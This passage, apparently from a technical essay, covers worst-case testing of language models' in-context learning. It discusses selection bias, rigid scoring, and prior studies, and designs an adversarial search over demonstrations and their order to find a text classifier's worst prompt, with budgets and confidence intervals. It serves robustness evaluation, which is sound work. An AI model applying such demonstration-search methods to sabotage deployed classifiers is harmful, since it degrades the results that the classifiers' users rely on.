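So the tester will most likely report a "worst task" with an accuracy of 50 or 55%, although all the tasks are equally easy. Scoring that task again on 400 new queries would probably give an accuracy between 76 and 84%. The queries must be new, because the old ones are part of the reason the task came last.

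Rescoring only the lowest-scoring task is also a mistake. A task with a true accuracy of 50% has about a 6% chance of scoring 70% or more on 20 queries, so the tester could miss it. Rescoring every task that got 65% or less catches a 50% task 94% of the time, but it also means rescoring about 17 of the 200 ordinary tasks.

Agarwal and colleagues used the same photographs to search and to score, but choosing the lowest score can't explain the 66-point fall they found. Each score used 1,000 photographs and has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so even the lowest of several thousand scores would be only about 5 points too low. When Sclar and colleagues compared search methods, they rescored the chosen formats on the full data. Selection is more likely to distort Cao and colleagues' worst scores, because each is the lowest of 11 scores for a single request. Having the model answer the worst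 wording several more times would show how much of the drop is due to the wording.

The scoring method can make correct answers count as failures. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts came from rigid scoring. A scorer that expects only the word "billing" may reject "This is a billing question". When another language model judged the answers instead, the differences between templates shrank substantially. In Sclar and colleagues' tests, a small change of format moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases when the answer had to start with the expected text, but in 11% when they only checked which allowed answer the model rated most likely.

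Scoring errors matter more in a worst-case test than in an ordinary one. If a scorer wrongly rejects 2% of answers overall but most answers to one odd prompt, the average score barely changes, but a search for the lowest score will select that prompt. Someone therefore needs to read the answers to the lowest-scoring prompts before the tester reports the results.

### What existing tests leave out

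None of these studies set out to build the complete test, so the gaps in the table aren't necessarily faults:

| Study | What varies | Search | Main parts missing for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Which correct examples the network gets | Greedy | Language, a solver with the same examples, fresh photographs for the final score |
| Sclar and colleagues | Prompt format | Thompson sampling | Unfamiliar tasks, a hostile user |
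| Cao and colleagues | Wording of the request | All 11 wordings | Demonstrations, a second scoring of the worst wording |
| Chen and colleagues | Order of demonstrations | All orders | A wide range of tasks, longer prompts |
| Qiu and colleagues | Correct edits to demonstrations | Random, plus three fixed placements | A real search, a reference solver |
| *HERO'S JOURNEY* | Names and examples in a rule-learning game | Random | A search for the worst version |
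| Nugent and Deng | Features of a generated scene | Evolutionary | Language, in-context learning |

In Qiu and colleagues' study, even a very small search over which demonstrations to edit lowered accuracy by 12 to 15 points. The researchers mostly chose the demonstrations at random, but they also tried editing those at the start, middle or end of the prompt. With 28 of the 32 demonstrations edited, Llama 2 7B scored 73% under random placement and 58% when the edits were at the end. Llama 3.1 8B was more sensitive to edits at the start. With 24 edited, it scored 95% under random placement and 83% when the edits came first.

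Randomly placed edits hardly affected the largest Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, even when every demonstration was edited. This is encouraging about recent models, but a search for the most harmful edits could still find a weakness that random ones miss.

Studies that report only averages can't serve as worst-case tests. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that most models do worse on paraphrased benchmark questions than on the originals. The average accuracy across models was 0.54 for both the first and the last paraphrase. These equal averages don't show whether the models failed on the same questions both times, which an adversary would want to know.

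### A complete test for a text classifier

Suppose the firm that sorts messages wants to sell its classifier to other companies, which will choose their own rules and examples. The firm wants to know how badly the classifier can do when every example is correct. The following design would measure this with about 140,000 model calls.

People tag 2,600 messages with 12 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the writer mentions money or asks for a reply. A task is a rule that labels each message "A" or "B". Each fact gives one rule, and each of the 66 pairs of facts gives three more ("both", "either" and "exactly one"), which makes 210 rules. The labels have no meaning of their own, so the model has to learn the rule from the demonstrations. For each rule, the tester draws queries so that "A" and "B" are right equally often, so always giving the same answer scores 50%.

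The adversary may choose the rule, which 16 of 600 messages to use as demonstrations, and their order. They can't falsify a label, change the instruction or choose the query. During the search they see the model's answers but not its weights, and they must finalize the prompt before the final queries arrive.

During the search, the reference solver is a program that goes through the 210 rules and discards any that contradict a demonstration. The tester allows a prompt only if all the remaining rules agree on at least 95% of queries. An informative demonstration can rule out half of the remaining rules, so eight could be enough to leave only one. But the program has an unfair advantage over the model because only the program has the list of rules. For the final score, five people who have never seen the list replace the program.

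| Step | Prompts | Queries per prompt | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rules and demonstrations | 300 | 20 | 6,000 |
| Every rule once | 210 | 20 | 4,200 |
| Greedy search on the worst 20 rules | 3,200 | 40 | 128,000 |
| Second scoring of the 20 prompts found | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Final scoring of the worst | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The greedy search takes each of the 16 demonstrations in turn, tries ten other messages in its place, and keeps the one that gives the largest excess error. Each scoring step uses messages that no earlier step has used as queries. Choosing the worst of 20 prompts is also a selection, so a final scoring follows the second one.

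Suppose that the worst prompt has an excess error of 48 points in the search and 33 in the second scoring. In the final scoring, the model gets 660 of the 1,000 queries right. The five people label 200 queries each and get 950 right. On 310 queries only the people are right, and on 20 only the model is. The excess error is 29 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26 to 32. (The interval doesn't allow for differences between people, and five is a small number.)

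The firm could then report that correct demonstrations can make the classifier's error at least 29 points higher than people's, compared with, say, 4 points on random prompts. The report should also give the number of calls, the limits on the adversary and the worst prompt, so that others can repeat the final scoring. Running the same search on the firm's usual sorting rule would show how much of the added error depends on the rule being unfamiliar.

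Planted failures would show what this search can find. Suppose the model fails whenever one particular message is among the demonstrations. For each rule, the search tries up to 176 of the 600 messages, including the starting ones, so it has about a 29% chance of trying the harmful one. Over 20 rules, it will almost certainly try that message at least once. But if the failure requires two particular messages together, the chance of trying that pair over all 20 rules is only about one in four. If the search found no failures, that would therefore be good evidence against failures triggered by a single message, but weak evidence against those that need a combination.

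### Whether worst cases are realistic

One reasonable objection is that a search will turn up prompts that nobody would send. Sclar and colleagues accept part of this objection and limit their search to formats that an ordinary user might plausibly choose. They also note that a developer who has found one format that works well can use it. If the developer writes the template, an attacker can't choose the format, so the worst one doesn't matter.

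A worst-case test should limit the adversary to what a real attacker can do. A test of robustness to hostile customers should vary the query and keep the template fixed. If customers can also add to the store of demonstrations, the test should let the adversary add as many as the store would accept. The worst prompt within those limits may look strange, but someone could send it.

If the attacker can only make some tasks more common, a tail average is more suitable than the single worst case. The tail average, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average error on the worst fraction α of tasks. If the attacker can make any task up to k times as common, the largest average error they can cause is exactly the tail average with α = 1/k.

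Suppose the excess error is 1 point on 95% of tasks, 10 points on 4% and 60 points on 1%:

| What the adversary can do | Fraction of tasks averaged | Average excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All | 2 points |
| Make any task up to 20 times as common | Worst 5% | 20 points |
| Make any task up to 100 times as common | Worst 1% | 60 points |

The firm could choose k from its own records. If the largest surge on record made one kind of message 20 times as common, the 5% tail is a sensible starting point.

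Tail averages also need a second scoring, because chance alone can lower them. If every task has a true accuracy of 80% and the tester scores each on 20 queries, the lowest 5% of scores average about 60%. A tail average leaves out any failures that the sample missed. Nugent and Deng found a similar limit in training. Networks trained on scenes found by an active search had a worst-case error 2.6 times lower than networks trained with the best alternative on each task, even though the alternatives included methods that give extra weight to the hardest random scenes.

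A tail average does not account for an attacker who sends the same prompt every time. To test against that attacker, the firm has to use the worst prompt it can find and assume that someone with a larger budget could find a worse one.
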